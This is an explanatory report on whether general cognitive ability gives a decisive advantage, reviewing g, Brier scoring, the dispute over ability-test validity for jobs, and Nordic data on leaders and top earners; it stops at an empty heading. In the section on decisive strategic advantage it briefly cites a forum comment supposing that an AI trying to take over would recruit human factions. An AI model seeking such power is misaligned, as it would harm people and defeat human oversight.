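# Does general cognitive ability give a decisive advantage in forecasting and decision-making?

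## What do general cognitive ability and decisive advantage mean?

General cognitive ability, which psychologists call *g*, is whatever scores on different mental tests have in common. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic, at finding the rule behind a row of shapes, and at repeating digits backwards. "Intelligence" has other meanings, but this report is about g, the one researchers can measure.

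For about a century, employers, schools and armies have used tests of g to select people. More recently, researchers have used forecasting tournaments to check whether high scorers also predict world events better, and AI systems now enter the same tournaments. People often use this research to support a much larger claim, that an agent with a large enough intellectual lead would defeat everyone else rather than just outperform them. Judging that claim takes some statistics and a careful definition of "advantage".

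### Where g comes from

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (one score doesn't help predict the other) to 1 (one score determines the other exactly).

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared six rankings of boys at a preparatory school, mainly 22 boys who took music lessons. The boys were ranked in Classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent, and the ability to tell apart two nearly identical notes on a one-stringed instrument. All fifteen correlations between the rankings were positive, from 0.40 (musical talent with telling notes apart) to 0.83 (Classics with French). Musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics, at 0.63, than with telling notes apart. Spearman concluded that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on "some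 common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

Twenty-two boys is a tiny sample, and a diligent boy will do well in French and Classics for reasons that have little to do with intellect. But the pattern, known as the positive manifold, has held up far better than most findings in psychology. *Illusory Essences*, which is otherwise critical of how psychologists treat such factors, notes a recent replication across 31 non-Western nations.

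Factor analysis derives g from the correlations between tests. In the simplest version, researchers put all the scores on a common scale, compute the correlation between every pair of tests, and find the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. That sum is the first principal component, and a person's g score is their value on it. Factor analysis proper also sets aside the part of each score that is peculiar to one test, but the results are usually close. If every pair of *k* tests correlated at the same *r*, the first component would account for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the total variation. Spearman's six measures correlate at 0.61 on average, which gives about 68 percent, compared with 17 percent for six unrelated measures.

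In modern test batteries, g usually explains less of the variation in scores than it did in Spearman's table. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, put the typical share at 40 to 60 percent. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* extracted g from four short tests taken by 76,783 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and got 38.9 percent. Swapping some of the tests for others produced a g that still correlated with the original at 0.8 or higher, so g does not depend much on the exact choice of tests. The rest of the variation is substantial and consists of narrower talents and measurement error. For example, the best musician in Spearman's school was far from the top intellectually.

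Psychologists distinguish several broad abilities below g, and two of them matter for forecasting and decisions. Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through a new problem without relying on prior knowledge. Crystallized intelligence is a person's accumulated knowledge and skill. Raymond Cattell, who drew the distinction, thought that people invest fluid intelligence in building crystallized intelligence, so that crystallized ability in one year depends on fluid ability and interest in school work the year before (*Antecedents of Interest and the Investment of Fluid Intelligence*). In a study of 200 British adults, older people had lower fluid scores and higher crystallized scores (von Stumm, 2012, *Investment Trait, Activity Engagement, and Age*). Someone forecasting a coup presumably needs both kinds of intelligence, since quick reasoning is of limited use without knowledge of the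 country.

None of this settles what g is. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) explains the disagreement by comparing thermometers with an economic index. Thermometers agree because a real temperature moves them all, whereas an economic index summarizes many numbers without causing any of them. Spearman's followers think g is like temperature, a single capacity behind all the scores. Conway and colleagues think it is more like the index. In their view, each test draws on several mental processes, and tests share enough of these processes to make their scores correlate. Abilities may also help one another grow. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* tracked people aged 14 to 25 and found that those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those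 with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary, which a single underlying cause does not predict. *Beyond Structure and Change*, a study of intellectual development, reaches an intermediate conclusion: g is a robust summary of how children differ in the ability they have reached, but by itself it does not organize how any one child changes.

The dispute hardly matters for predicting who will do well, because an index can predict performance without causing it. It matters more for claims about an agent with "much more g", because on the overlap view there is no single thing to have more of. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies the same analysis to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. The benchmarks also correlated positively. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, and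 64 percent among those released after reasoning models arrived in late 2024. The second figure is based on four models, so it is only weak evidence of a fall.

### What a correlation is worth

The standard deviation (SD) is the usual measure of how spread out a group's scores are. IQ tests have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so an IQ of 115 is one SD above the mean, or at about the 84th percentile. IQ describes a person's position relative to other people, so it is unclear what a score far outside the human range would mean.

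If a test correlates at 0.5 with success at some task, the best guess for a person one standard deviation above the mean on the test is that they will do half a standard deviation better than average on the task (0.5 × 1). That puts them at about the 69th percentile on the task, compared with the 84th on the test. Psychologists still disagree about the correlation for actual jobs.

Squaring the correlation of 0.5 gives 0.25, so the test explains 25 percent of the variance in results. "Explains" is a statistical term here and doesn't imply causation. The other 75 percent reflects effort, experience, health, luck, flaws in how success is measured, and anything else the test misses. Among people with the same test score, results would still have an SD of √0.75, or about 0.87, compared with 1 in the whole group.

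So the same 0.5 can look large or small depending on how one reports it. An employer who hires thousands of people would find it useful, but it would be much less useful to someone betting on how one particular applicant will turn out.

### The Brier score and calibration

Most forecasting researchers measure success with a score that Brier, a meteorologist, proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower scores are better.

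If a forecaster gives an event a 70 percent chance and it happens, the gap is 0.3 and the score is 0.3² = 0.09. If it doesn't happen, the score is 0.7² = 0.49. This is the one-sided version, which runs from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including the 30 percent the forecaster gave to the event *not* happening. If the event happens, the same forecast then scores 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 2.

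Both versions are in current use and are easy to confuse. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running comparison of AI and human forecasters, uses the one-sided version, in which always answering "50 percent" earns 0.25. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, does the same. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) scored a large geopolitical tournament on the 0-to-2 scale, where the same answer earns 0.50. A score of 0.20 from that tournament is therefore better than a 0.15 from ForecastBench, even though the number is higher, because it equals 0.10 on ForecastBench's scale.

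Halving the two-sided score fixes this for yes-or-no questions, but not for questions with more options. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which also uses the 0-to-2 scale, gives the score for spreading probability evenly over *C* options as (*C* − 1)/*C*, which is 0.50 for two options and 0.80 for five. Even on the same scale, a set of questions with obvious answers makes everyone's score look better. Scores can be safely compared only between forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time.

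The score squares the error so that forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe. If an event has a 70 percent chance, a forecaster who says 70 will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on the one-sided scale. One who says 90 to look decisive will average 0.25, no better than someone who always says 50. The 0.21 is well above zero, but it is the best anyone can do without knowing more about the event.

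Calibration is a narrower quality. Forecasters are well calibrated if events they give a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way and found that the forecasters were overconfident at the top of the scale. When they put the chance of rain at 80 percent or more, it rained about half the time.

To be useful, a well-calibrated forecaster must also distinguish the occasions when an event is likely from those when it is unlikely, which is most of the skill. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who said "30 percent" every time would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored 0.42 on the two-sided scale. The actual forecasts scored better, at 0.19, because they gave rain a high probability on the wet occasions and a low one on the dry occasions.

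### Average, head-to-head and decisive advantage

"Intelligence gives an advantage" can mean at least three things, and arguments about powerful minds tend to slide from one to another.

An *average advantage* means that more intelligent people get better results on the whole. This is the weakest claim, and any positive correlation between intelligence and results is enough to support it. A *head-to-head advantage* means that the more intelligent party wins most single contests against a less intelligent one. A *decisive advantage* is a lead large enough to win nearly every contest that matters, even when the opponents work together.

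On the task with a correlation of 0.5, a person one SD above the mean would beat someone of exactly average ability about 66 percent of the time, assuming that test scores and results both follow the bell curve. That is an advantage, but not a very reliable one. Against ten average rivals who each compete separately, the same person would come first about 20 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent by chance. Winning 95 percent of single contests would take a gap of about four SDs, or 60 IQ points, if the relationship stays linear that far out. All these figures assume that the rivals don't share what they know or work together against the more able person.

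But small edges can accumulate over repeated contests, provided that luck is independent each time and no single loss ends the game. Under those conditions, someone with a 66 percent chance of winning each contest will win most of 25 contests about 95 percent of the time. If the other 75 percent of the variation comes from lasting factors, such as a rival's experience, money or friends, repetition favors whoever has more of them, and the more intelligent party may keep losing.

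The strongest form of decisive advantage is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry adds that this depends on the agent's situation, since a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It also notes that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a ruler has to survive any retaliation. For states, according to *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a decisive *military* advantage would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. Being generally cleverer than the other side does not obviously do that.

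No historical case cleanly tests whether cognitive ability gives a decisive advantage. Under KatjaGrace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated an empire of millions. Others answered that the Spaniards were helped by epidemics and a great many local allies. A later commenter thought the allies were no objection, because an AI trying to take over would recruit human factions too. Both sides have a point, but the definition leaves open whether the opponents combine, and defeating "all opponents combined" is only a hard test if they do. The Spaniards also had better weapons and immunity, and there is no sign that they would have scored higher on a mental test.

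Evidence of an average advantage supports a claim of decisive advantage only if the gap in ability is much wider than the gaps between people, ability counts for more than luck and resources in the contests that matter, and the losing side can neither unite nor catch up. The questions are how large an advantage g gives in work, decisions and forecasting, whether that advantage levels off among the most able, and whether the evidence on these points, or the results of AI forecasters, makes those conditions likely.

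## How well does cognitive ability predict job performance?

For about 25 years, the standard estimate of the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51. It came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which summarized 85 years of research on 19 ways of choosing employees. Newer estimates are 0.31 and 0.22. The raw correlations are even smaller. Researchers correct them for flaws in the data, and much of the disagreement is about one of those corrections.

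Psychologists call the correlation between test scores and job performance the test's validity. The criterion is the proxy they use for performance, usually a supervisor's rating.

### From 0.51 to 0.22

The 0.51 figure comes from John Hunter's work on the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), a set of tests that US employment offices used to steer jobseekers toward suitable work. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) revisited those data in *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* and counted 515 studies and 38,620 people. Of those studies, 425 measured job performance and 90 measured success in training. Hunter corrected the raw correlations for errors in the ratings and for the narrow spread of ability among people who already hold the same job. The 0.51 figure applies to jobs of medium complexity, and the studies behind it are all at least 50 years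 old.

The estimate of 0.31 comes from a 2022 reanalysis by the psychologist Paul Sackett and three colleagues. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain it for a wider audience in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. The data set covered 884 studies and 88,894 people, according to Kulikowski (2023), a critic, in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), also critics, report in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* that 88 percent of the studies again used GATB data. The main change was in how the data were treated. Sackett's group corrected for errors in the ratings but left out the correction for narrow spread.

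The lowest estimate comes from *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023), in which Sackett and colleagues analyzed a new set of studies from this century, covering 153 samples and 40,740 people. The average raw correlation was 0.16. It rose to 0.22 after they corrected every study for errors in the performance ratings, and corrected for the narrow spread of test scores only in studies that tested people before measuring their performance. The corrected correlation varied across settings with a standard deviation of 0.11, so it would range from about 0.08 to 0.36 in the middle 80 percent of settings.

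### How the two corrections work

Suppose two supervisors rate the same employees and their ratings correlate at 0.60. Psychologists treat that correlation as the reliability of one supervisor's rating. The rest of the rating is peculiar to the supervisor, and no test of the employee can predict it. If a rating consists of real performance plus unrelated error, the error dilutes the correlation by the square root of the reliability. Dividing by the same number undoes the dilution:

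corrected *r* = observed *r* / √reliability

Dividing an observed correlation of 0.16 by 0.775, the square root of a reliability of 0.60, gives a corrected validity of 0.21. For the same observed correlation, less reliable ratings lead to a higher corrected validity. Salgado and Moscoso cite earlier meta-analyses with an average reliability of 0.52, which would give 0.22. The correction also counts everything the two supervisors agree on as performance, so if both favor employees who are good company, that bias remains.

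The other correction is for range restriction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the employees' scores bunch together, while differences in effort, health and luck remain as large as before. The test then seems to matter less than it would among everyone who applied. Let *U* be the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. Among employees, measured in standard deviations of performance, the test accounts for a spread of *r* and everything else for a spread of √(1 − *r*²). Among applicants the part due to the test is *U* times as large and the rest stays the same. The correlation among applicants is the test's part divided by the total:

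corrected *r* = *Ur* / √(*U*²*r*² + 1 − *r*²)

The correction for range restriction works if an extra point on the test predicts the same gain in performance among applicants as among employees, and if the scatter around that trend is also the same. Researchers should correct for unreliability first, because they usually estimate reliability from employees, whose range is already narrow.

Estimates of *U* for the GATB data differ a good deal. Hunter's was 1.49. Salgado and Moscoso's figure works out at 1.30, and Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *A reply to commentaries*, adjust that down to 1.16. From a newer batch of GATB studies they get 1.06. Starting from 0.16 and a reliability of 0.60, the results are:

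| Estimate of range restriction | *U* | Corrected validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Sackett and colleagues, newer GATB studies | 1.06 | 0.22 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, as adjusted by Sackett and colleagues | 1.16 | 0.24 |
| Salgado and Moscoso, unadjusted | 1.30 | 0.26 |
| Hunter | 1.49 | 0.30 |

Correcting for errors in the ratings adds 0.05, and correcting for range restriction adds between 0 and 0.09. No row gets near 0.51. Hunter's raw correlations were higher, averaging 0.26 for technicians and skilled workers. The same two corrections, with Hunter's *U*, raise that to 0.47. Without the range correction it would be 0.34, and replacing 0.26 with this century's 0.16 lowers it to 0.21. By this rough estimate, half of the fall from 0.47 to 0.21 comes from dropping the range correction and half from lower raw correlations. The comparison isn't exact, since the newer studies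 cover jobs of all kinds.

### The dispute over range restriction

Researchers validate a test in two main ways. In a predictive study, they test applicants, wait, and then measure how well the people who got the job perform. In a concurrent study, they test current employees and collect their performance ratings at about the same time. Concurrent studies are quicker and make up about 80 percent of the studies in this literature, but they provide no applicant scores to compare with the employees' scores. Meta-analysts therefore tended to take *U* from the predictive studies and apply it to both kinds of study.

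Sackett and colleagues think this was a mistake. In a predictive study, the employer has often used the test itself to hire, which can greatly narrow the range of scores. In a concurrent study, the employer hired the staff another way, such as by interview, so test scores narrow only to the extent that the interview picked the people the test would have picked. If hiring reduces the standard deviation of interview scores to a fraction *v* of its original value, and interview and test scores correlate at *c*, then the standard deviation of test scores falls to √(1 − *c*²(1 − *v*²)) of its original value.

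If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve, *v* is 0.41 and the employees' test scores keep 89 percent of their original spread. In the worked example, correcting for this would raise the correlation only from 0.21 to 0.23. For the spread to fall to Hunter's 67 percent, the interview and the test would have to correlate at about 0.81. According to Sackett and colleagues, different selection methods rarely correlate above 0.5.

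Hunter had no applicant scores, so he pooled the employees from every job and used them in place of applicants. The pool's standard deviation was about 50 percent larger than the standard deviation within a typical job. Sackett's group did the same with the newer GATB studies, which cover about 38,000 people. They reduced the pooled standard deviation by 10 percent, because people who apply for one job vary a little less than the whole workforce does. The result was only 6 percent larger than the standard deviation within a typical job.

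In *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, Oh, Le and Roth (2023) criticized the decision to leave out the correction for range restriction and described conditions under which range restriction would be substantial even in concurrent studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) replied in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis* that such conditions exist but are uncommon, and that they favor correcting wherever the necessary information is available. They calculated that range restriction has a large effect only when the hiring method correlates with the test above about 0.70 and the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer.

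Ones and Viswesvaran also argue more broadly that when a study doesn't report how employees were hired, this doesn't show that their range was wide. Whatever the hiring method, the range narrows because weak employees leave, strong ones get promoted out of the job, and the best candidates turn offers down. The GATB manual also reports a standard deviation for each sample, and Ones and Viswesvaran say these support Hunter. They reject caution as a reason for making no correction, since "conservative estimates are by definition biased estimates". Their point seems right, though limited. Making no correction means setting *U* to 1, which is also an assumption and is bound to be somewhat too low in most workplaces.

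They also cite evidence that raw validities are about the same in predictive and concurrent studies, which would suggest about the same amount of range restriction. Sackett and colleagues reply that the comparison has to separate predictive studies where the employer used the test to hire from those where the employer only gave it. A 1984 meta-analysis by Neal Schmitt and colleagues did this and found the order that Sackett's argument implies. The average raw validity of ability tests was 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer had not used the test to hire, and 0.26 where the employer had.

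The critics disagree about why the range would be narrow. Kulikowski argues that people drift into jobs that match their ability, and that interviews and degree requirements screen for ability without a test. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt that this happened much in the GATB studies, because only 4 percent of those studies involved jobs that required a degree and people are poor judges of their own ability. They concede that nobody has a solid explanation for a figure as extreme as Hunter's. They defend it by arguing that the employment offices were advising unemployed people who could in principle have taken any of the jobs, so the whole workforce was the applicant pool.

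This last argument changes the question somewhat. An employer wants to know how well a test separates applicants, while someone asking how much ability matters in general may also care about people who would never apply. Including them justifies a larger correction, but a more speculative one, because it uses the trend among people who hold a job to guess how everyone else would have done in it.

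Sackett's case against applying one large correction to every study looks strong, but the case for making no correction is weaker. The choice of correction changes the estimate by a few hundredths when the raw correlation is 0.16, and by much more when it is 0.26 or above. The two sides still disagree. In September 2025, six of Sackett's critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published a joint defense of ability tests in hiring and admissions (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, *In defence of cognitive ability testing*).

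### Complex jobs

Cognitive ability predicts performance better in more complex jobs. The table shows Hunter's GATB results, as Ones and Viswesvaran report them. An added column gives the raw figures corrected only for rating errors, using a reliability of 0.60.

| Type of job | Studies | Raw | Rating errors only | Plus range, if employers hired on the test | Plus range, if they hired on other grounds |
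|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 36 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Complex set-up work | 17 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Technician and skilled | 151 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Semiskilled | 201 | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Unskilled | 20 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The last column uses a method that Hunter, Schmidt and Huy Le published in 2006 for indirect range restriction, which occurs when employers choose people on something other than the test. The method assumes that selection narrowed the range of ability itself, which test scores measure imperfectly, so it produces larger corrections. Ones and Viswesvaran recommend these figures. The same raw correlation of 0.32 can therefore become 0.41 or 0.74, depending on the statistical method.

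The ranking of the jobs doesn't depend on that choice, because the raw correlations put them in the same order. If anything, the raw figures understate the gap. Sackett and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of managers have a reliability of only 0.46, against 0.61 for other employees. Correcting for a reliability of 0.46 raises the correlation for managers from 0.32 to 0.47, before any range correction.

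Kulikowski objects to comparing the newer figure of 0.31 with the older 0.51, because the older one was for medium-complexity jobs and the newer one combines all levels. The objection is fair, but complexity can't explain the whole difference, because the figure for technicians and skilled workers, who are in the middle of the table, is 0.34 when corrected for rating errors alone.

The lower figure for this century is harder to explain. Work has become more complex, so validity should have gone up, and Cucina and Hayes call the reported fall a paradox. Sackett and colleagues answer that employers now also put more weight on teamwork and getting along with people, so the idea of good performance is broader and ability may predict a smaller part of it. That is plausible, but they offer it as a hypothesis.

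Ones and Viswesvaran suspect instead that the later studies are unrepresentative. By 2000 most psychologists considered the value of ability tests settled, so later studies may have come disproportionately from researchers who wanted to show that adding some new test improved prediction. Sackett's group checked this by comparing studies that found such an improvement, studies that tested for one without finding it, and studies that didn't test for one. The validity of ability tests was no different across the three groups. Unpublished studies from consultants gave similar results to the published ones.

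### Supervisors' ratings and hands-on tests

Nearly all these figures describe how well ability predicts a supervisor's opinion. When researchers watch people do the work, ability predicts much better.

The best-known example is Project A, a large US Army research program of the 1980s. Soldiers carried out tasks such as fixing a broken radio while a trained observer checked off each step. They also took tests of job knowledge, and supervisors and peers rated them. Cucina and Hayes report that, after correction for range restriction, ability correlated at 0.65 with general soldiering proficiency (0.47 uncorrected) and at 0.63 with core technical proficiency (0.43 uncorrected). Ability correlated at 0.15 with a factor drawn from the ratings.

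That contrast is somewhat exaggerated. The proficiency scores included written tests of knowledge, which resemble ability tests, and some people do well on any written test. The 0.15 is the correlation with what the ratings shared simply because they were ratings, presumably including how much people liked the soldier. Ability would probably have correlated more strongly with an ordinary overall rating. Cleaner comparisons still show a large gap. In another set of studies that Hunter collected, ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on tests and at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings, after correction for measurement error but not for range restriction. Across four branches of the US military, the general entrance test correlated at 0.44 with hands-on performance.

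Supervisors seem to be judging, at least in part, something other than how well people do the work. In data that Cucina and Hayes present, supervisors' ratings correlated at only 0.20 with scores on work simulations, or 0.35 after correction. They also report a correlation of 0.27 between reasoning test scores and how well 14,892 people could hit a stationary target with a handgun. That is higher than the correlation between cognitive ability and job ratings in this century's studies, which they take as a sign that something is wrong with the ratings.

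Sackett and colleagues accept that ratings are an imperfect criterion. But a hands-on test measures what people can do for a short time while being observed, which psychologists call maximum performance. Employers mostly get typical performance, the ordinary level over months, which depends more on effort. Cucina and Hayes doubt that this distinction explains much. In Project A, personality scores predicted the proficiency measures at about 0.25 and the ratings factor at 0.18. If everyone had been trying their hardest on the tests, personality should have mattered less for the test results than for the ratings.

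The right criterion depends on the question. A supervisor's rating may capture things that matter to an employer who needs reliable colleagues but that a radio repair test misses. Hands-on test results are more informative on the narrower question of whether more able people do difficult tasks better. Scoring a forecast against what happened is closer to a hands-on test than to a supervisor's rating.

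Ability also predicts learning well. Across ten Navy training schools with 26,097 trainees, its validity was 0.55. Sackett and colleagues agree that ability is still the best available predictor where training is long and expensive, but they add that nobody has yet recalculated the training figures to account for their argument about range restriction. The usual explanation for why ability helps at work is that more able people learn more about the job, and learn it sooner.

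### Ability compared with other selection methods

Schmidt and Hunter ranked ability tests near the top of their list, level with structured interviews (in which every applicant gets the same planned questions) and just behind work samples (in which applicants do a piece of the job). The 2022 reanalysis lowered most of the estimates, and those for ability tests and work samples fell the most. The last column below gives the 10th percentile across settings, which is the validity that nine in ten employers could expect to exceed.

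| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues, 2022 analysis | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Scored life history | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

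Cognitive ability drops from fifth place to twelfth among methods of predicting job performance if its figure is 0.23, an early version of the estimate from this century's studies. But the figures for the other methods draw on research from any period, and they might fall too if limited to recent studies.

Structured interviews' place at the top of the list is less certain than it looks. Kulikowski notes that their estimate draws on 105 studies and 7,864 people, less than a tenth as many people as the ability estimate. The term "structured interview" also covers many different procedures, and validity ranges from 0.18 to 0.66 in the middle 80 percent of settings. Ability tests are cheap and ready-made, whereas an interview has to suit the job, and a careless one may have almost no predictive value.

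Job knowledge tests and work samples are suitable only for people who already know the work. They also partly measure ability indirectly. Cucina and Hayes calculate an average correlation of 0.50 between ability and job knowledge, so an employer who replaces an ability test with a knowledge test still selects partly on ability. Ability can therefore still matter even though knowledge tests have higher validity. What people have already done with their ability may be a better guide to job performance than the ability alone.

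Employers usually combine several methods, so it is useful to know how much each one adds. Schmidt and Hunter estimated a validity of 0.63 for an ability test combined with a structured interview. Sackett and colleagues found that giving ability no weight in a combination of six methods lowers validity from 0.66 to 0.46 on the old estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 on the new ones.

### Choosing between two applicants

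Suppose two applicants are alike except that one scores 15 IQ points higher. At Schmidt and Hunter's validity estimate of 0.51, the higher scorer will perform better on the job 66 percent of the time, so an employer who always picks the higher scorer will choose the worse performer about a third of the time. At a validity of 0.31, the higher scorer will perform better 59 percent of the time, and at 0.22, 56 percent. With a gap of 30 points, the chances are 80, 68 and 63 percent.

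Errors in predicting individual performance average out over many hires. An employer who hires the top tenth of applicants by test score can expect the average recruit to perform at about the 65th percentile of all applicants if the test's validity is 0.22, the 71st if it is 0.31, and the 81st if it is 0.51.

If a cognitive test has a validity (correlation with job performance) of 0.51, one worker must outscore another by about 4 standard deviations to have a 95 percent chance of being the better worker. The required gap is about 7 standard deviations at a validity of 0.31 and about 10 at 0.22. Ten standard deviations is 150 IQ points, more than the difference between almost any two people.

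## Do the most intelligent people reach the top?

The studies of job performance compare people who already have jobs, so they don't show who gets the most powerful and best-paid ones. Much of the evidence on that comes from Sweden, which for decades gave nearly every young man an intelligence test and keeps tax and employment records that researchers can link to the results. Swedish leaders are more intelligent than average, but less intelligent than Swedish doctors.

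### Swedish politicians and chief executives

Swedish men took the test at about 18, when they enlisted for military service. It covered reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. The military scored it from 1 to 9. Most steps on this scale are half a standard deviation wide, and the best 4 percent get a 9. A psychologist also interviewed the conscripts and rated qualities such as maturity, energy and emotional stability.

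*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) linked these scores to records of more than 200,000 people who ran for national or local office between 1982 and 2010. It also covered other elite occupations. For 2011, the table shows how far above the average for Swedish men the men in each occupation scored, in SDs rounded to the nearest 0.05. The pay figures include women.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Leadership score | Average pay (thousand kronor) |
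|---|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.20 | 0.70 | 640 |
| Academic economists | 1.00 | 0.35 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.90 | 0.70 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more staff | 0.85 | 0.90 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 0.70 | 0.75 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 staff | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 0.60 | 0.65 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 staff | 0.35 | 0.45 | 676 |

The chief executives of the larger firms average about 113 on the IQ scale and the doctors about 118, but the executives earn three times as much.

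The two scores are not fully independent. Only men who scored at least 5 on the cognitive test got a leadership score, and the psychologist saw the cognitive result before the interview. Even so, the scores correlate at only 0.34, and the occupations rank quite differently on them. Academic economists, for example, come second on the cognitive score and last on the leadership score.

Within politics, average ability rises with rank. Losing candidates scored slightly above the population average, local councillors scored higher, and mayors and members of parliament scored higher still. To test whether rich families produce both high scores and political careers, Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings. The gap in cognitive scores was 70 percent as large as the gap between politicians and the whole population, so family background explains less than a third of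 the politicians' lead. The incomes of the politicians' fathers were also spread almost evenly across the income distribution.

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military tests to study 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The chief executives' average cognitive ability rose steadily with company size. Those who ran firms with less than 100 million kronor in assets (about $13 million) averaged 0.45 SD above the population. The 148 who ran firms with more than 10 billion kronor averaged 1.04 SD above it, about the same as engineers.

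The typical chief executive of one of these very large firms scored higher than 83 percent of men on cognitive ability and 92 percent on the psychologist's rating, and was taller than 74 percent. Fewer than a fifth of these chief executives were in the top 5 percent on cognitive ability. Adams and colleagues estimated how much each trait contributed to a man's chance of becoming a chief executive, giving weights of 58 percent to the psychologist's rating, 31 percent to cognitive ability and 12 percent to height. On a score combining the three traits with these weights, the typical large-firm chief executive was ahead of 95 percent of men.

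That still left more than 60,000 men with a better combination. Many of them presumably never wanted to run a company, but about 18,000 worked in corporate management, more than 100 for every large-firm chief executive. Adams and colleagues conclude that a good mix of these traits may be necessary for reaching the top but is far from sufficient. They suggest that experience, early connections and a lucky start also help explain who gets there, though they didn't measure any of these.

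### Ability among the highest earners

Another way to define the top is by income. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) compared the average ability of 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the military test across levels of earnings around age 40. Average ability rose strongly with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then leveled off at about 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them.

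Keuschnigg and colleagues found a similar but weaker plateau for occupational prestige. According to Linköping University (2023), cognitive ability doesn't follow the prestige ranking among accountants, doctors, lawyers, professors, judges and members of parliament. Some of these groups still differ in ability. In Dal Bó's data, doctors score half a standard deviation higher than members of parliament.

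The plateau seen in Swedish earnings data has not appeared in Finland or Norway. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) repeated the analysis with Finnish military tests and earnings at ages 35 to 45. The Finnish and Swedish curves were almost the same for the bottom 90 percent of earners, but above that the Swedish curve flattened and the Finnish one steepened. The Finnish wage data did not show differences within the top 1 percent, which if anything should have made the curve look flatter. A later study by Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Terviö covered more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. Its abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), reports that in both countries ability rises most steeply with earnings among the very highest earners.

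Nobody has explained the difference. Terviö suggested that high earners in the two countries might split their income differently between wages and capital gains, or that future high earners in Sweden might have taken the test less seriously. To explain the difference, either effect would have to be limited almost entirely to the top tenth of earners. He couldn't think of a reason the two economies would reward ability so differently.

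The Swedish plateau doesn't look like a general pattern, since it doesn't appear in Finland or Norway. The shape of the curve is disputed, but top earners' scores are similar in all three countries. The highest earners are clearly more intelligent than average, but most of them are not exceptionally intelligent. In Finland and Norway, the top 1 percent of earners score about 1 SD higher than median earners, and in Finland, 29 percent of them had the top score on the nine-point scale.

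### Is there a threshold?

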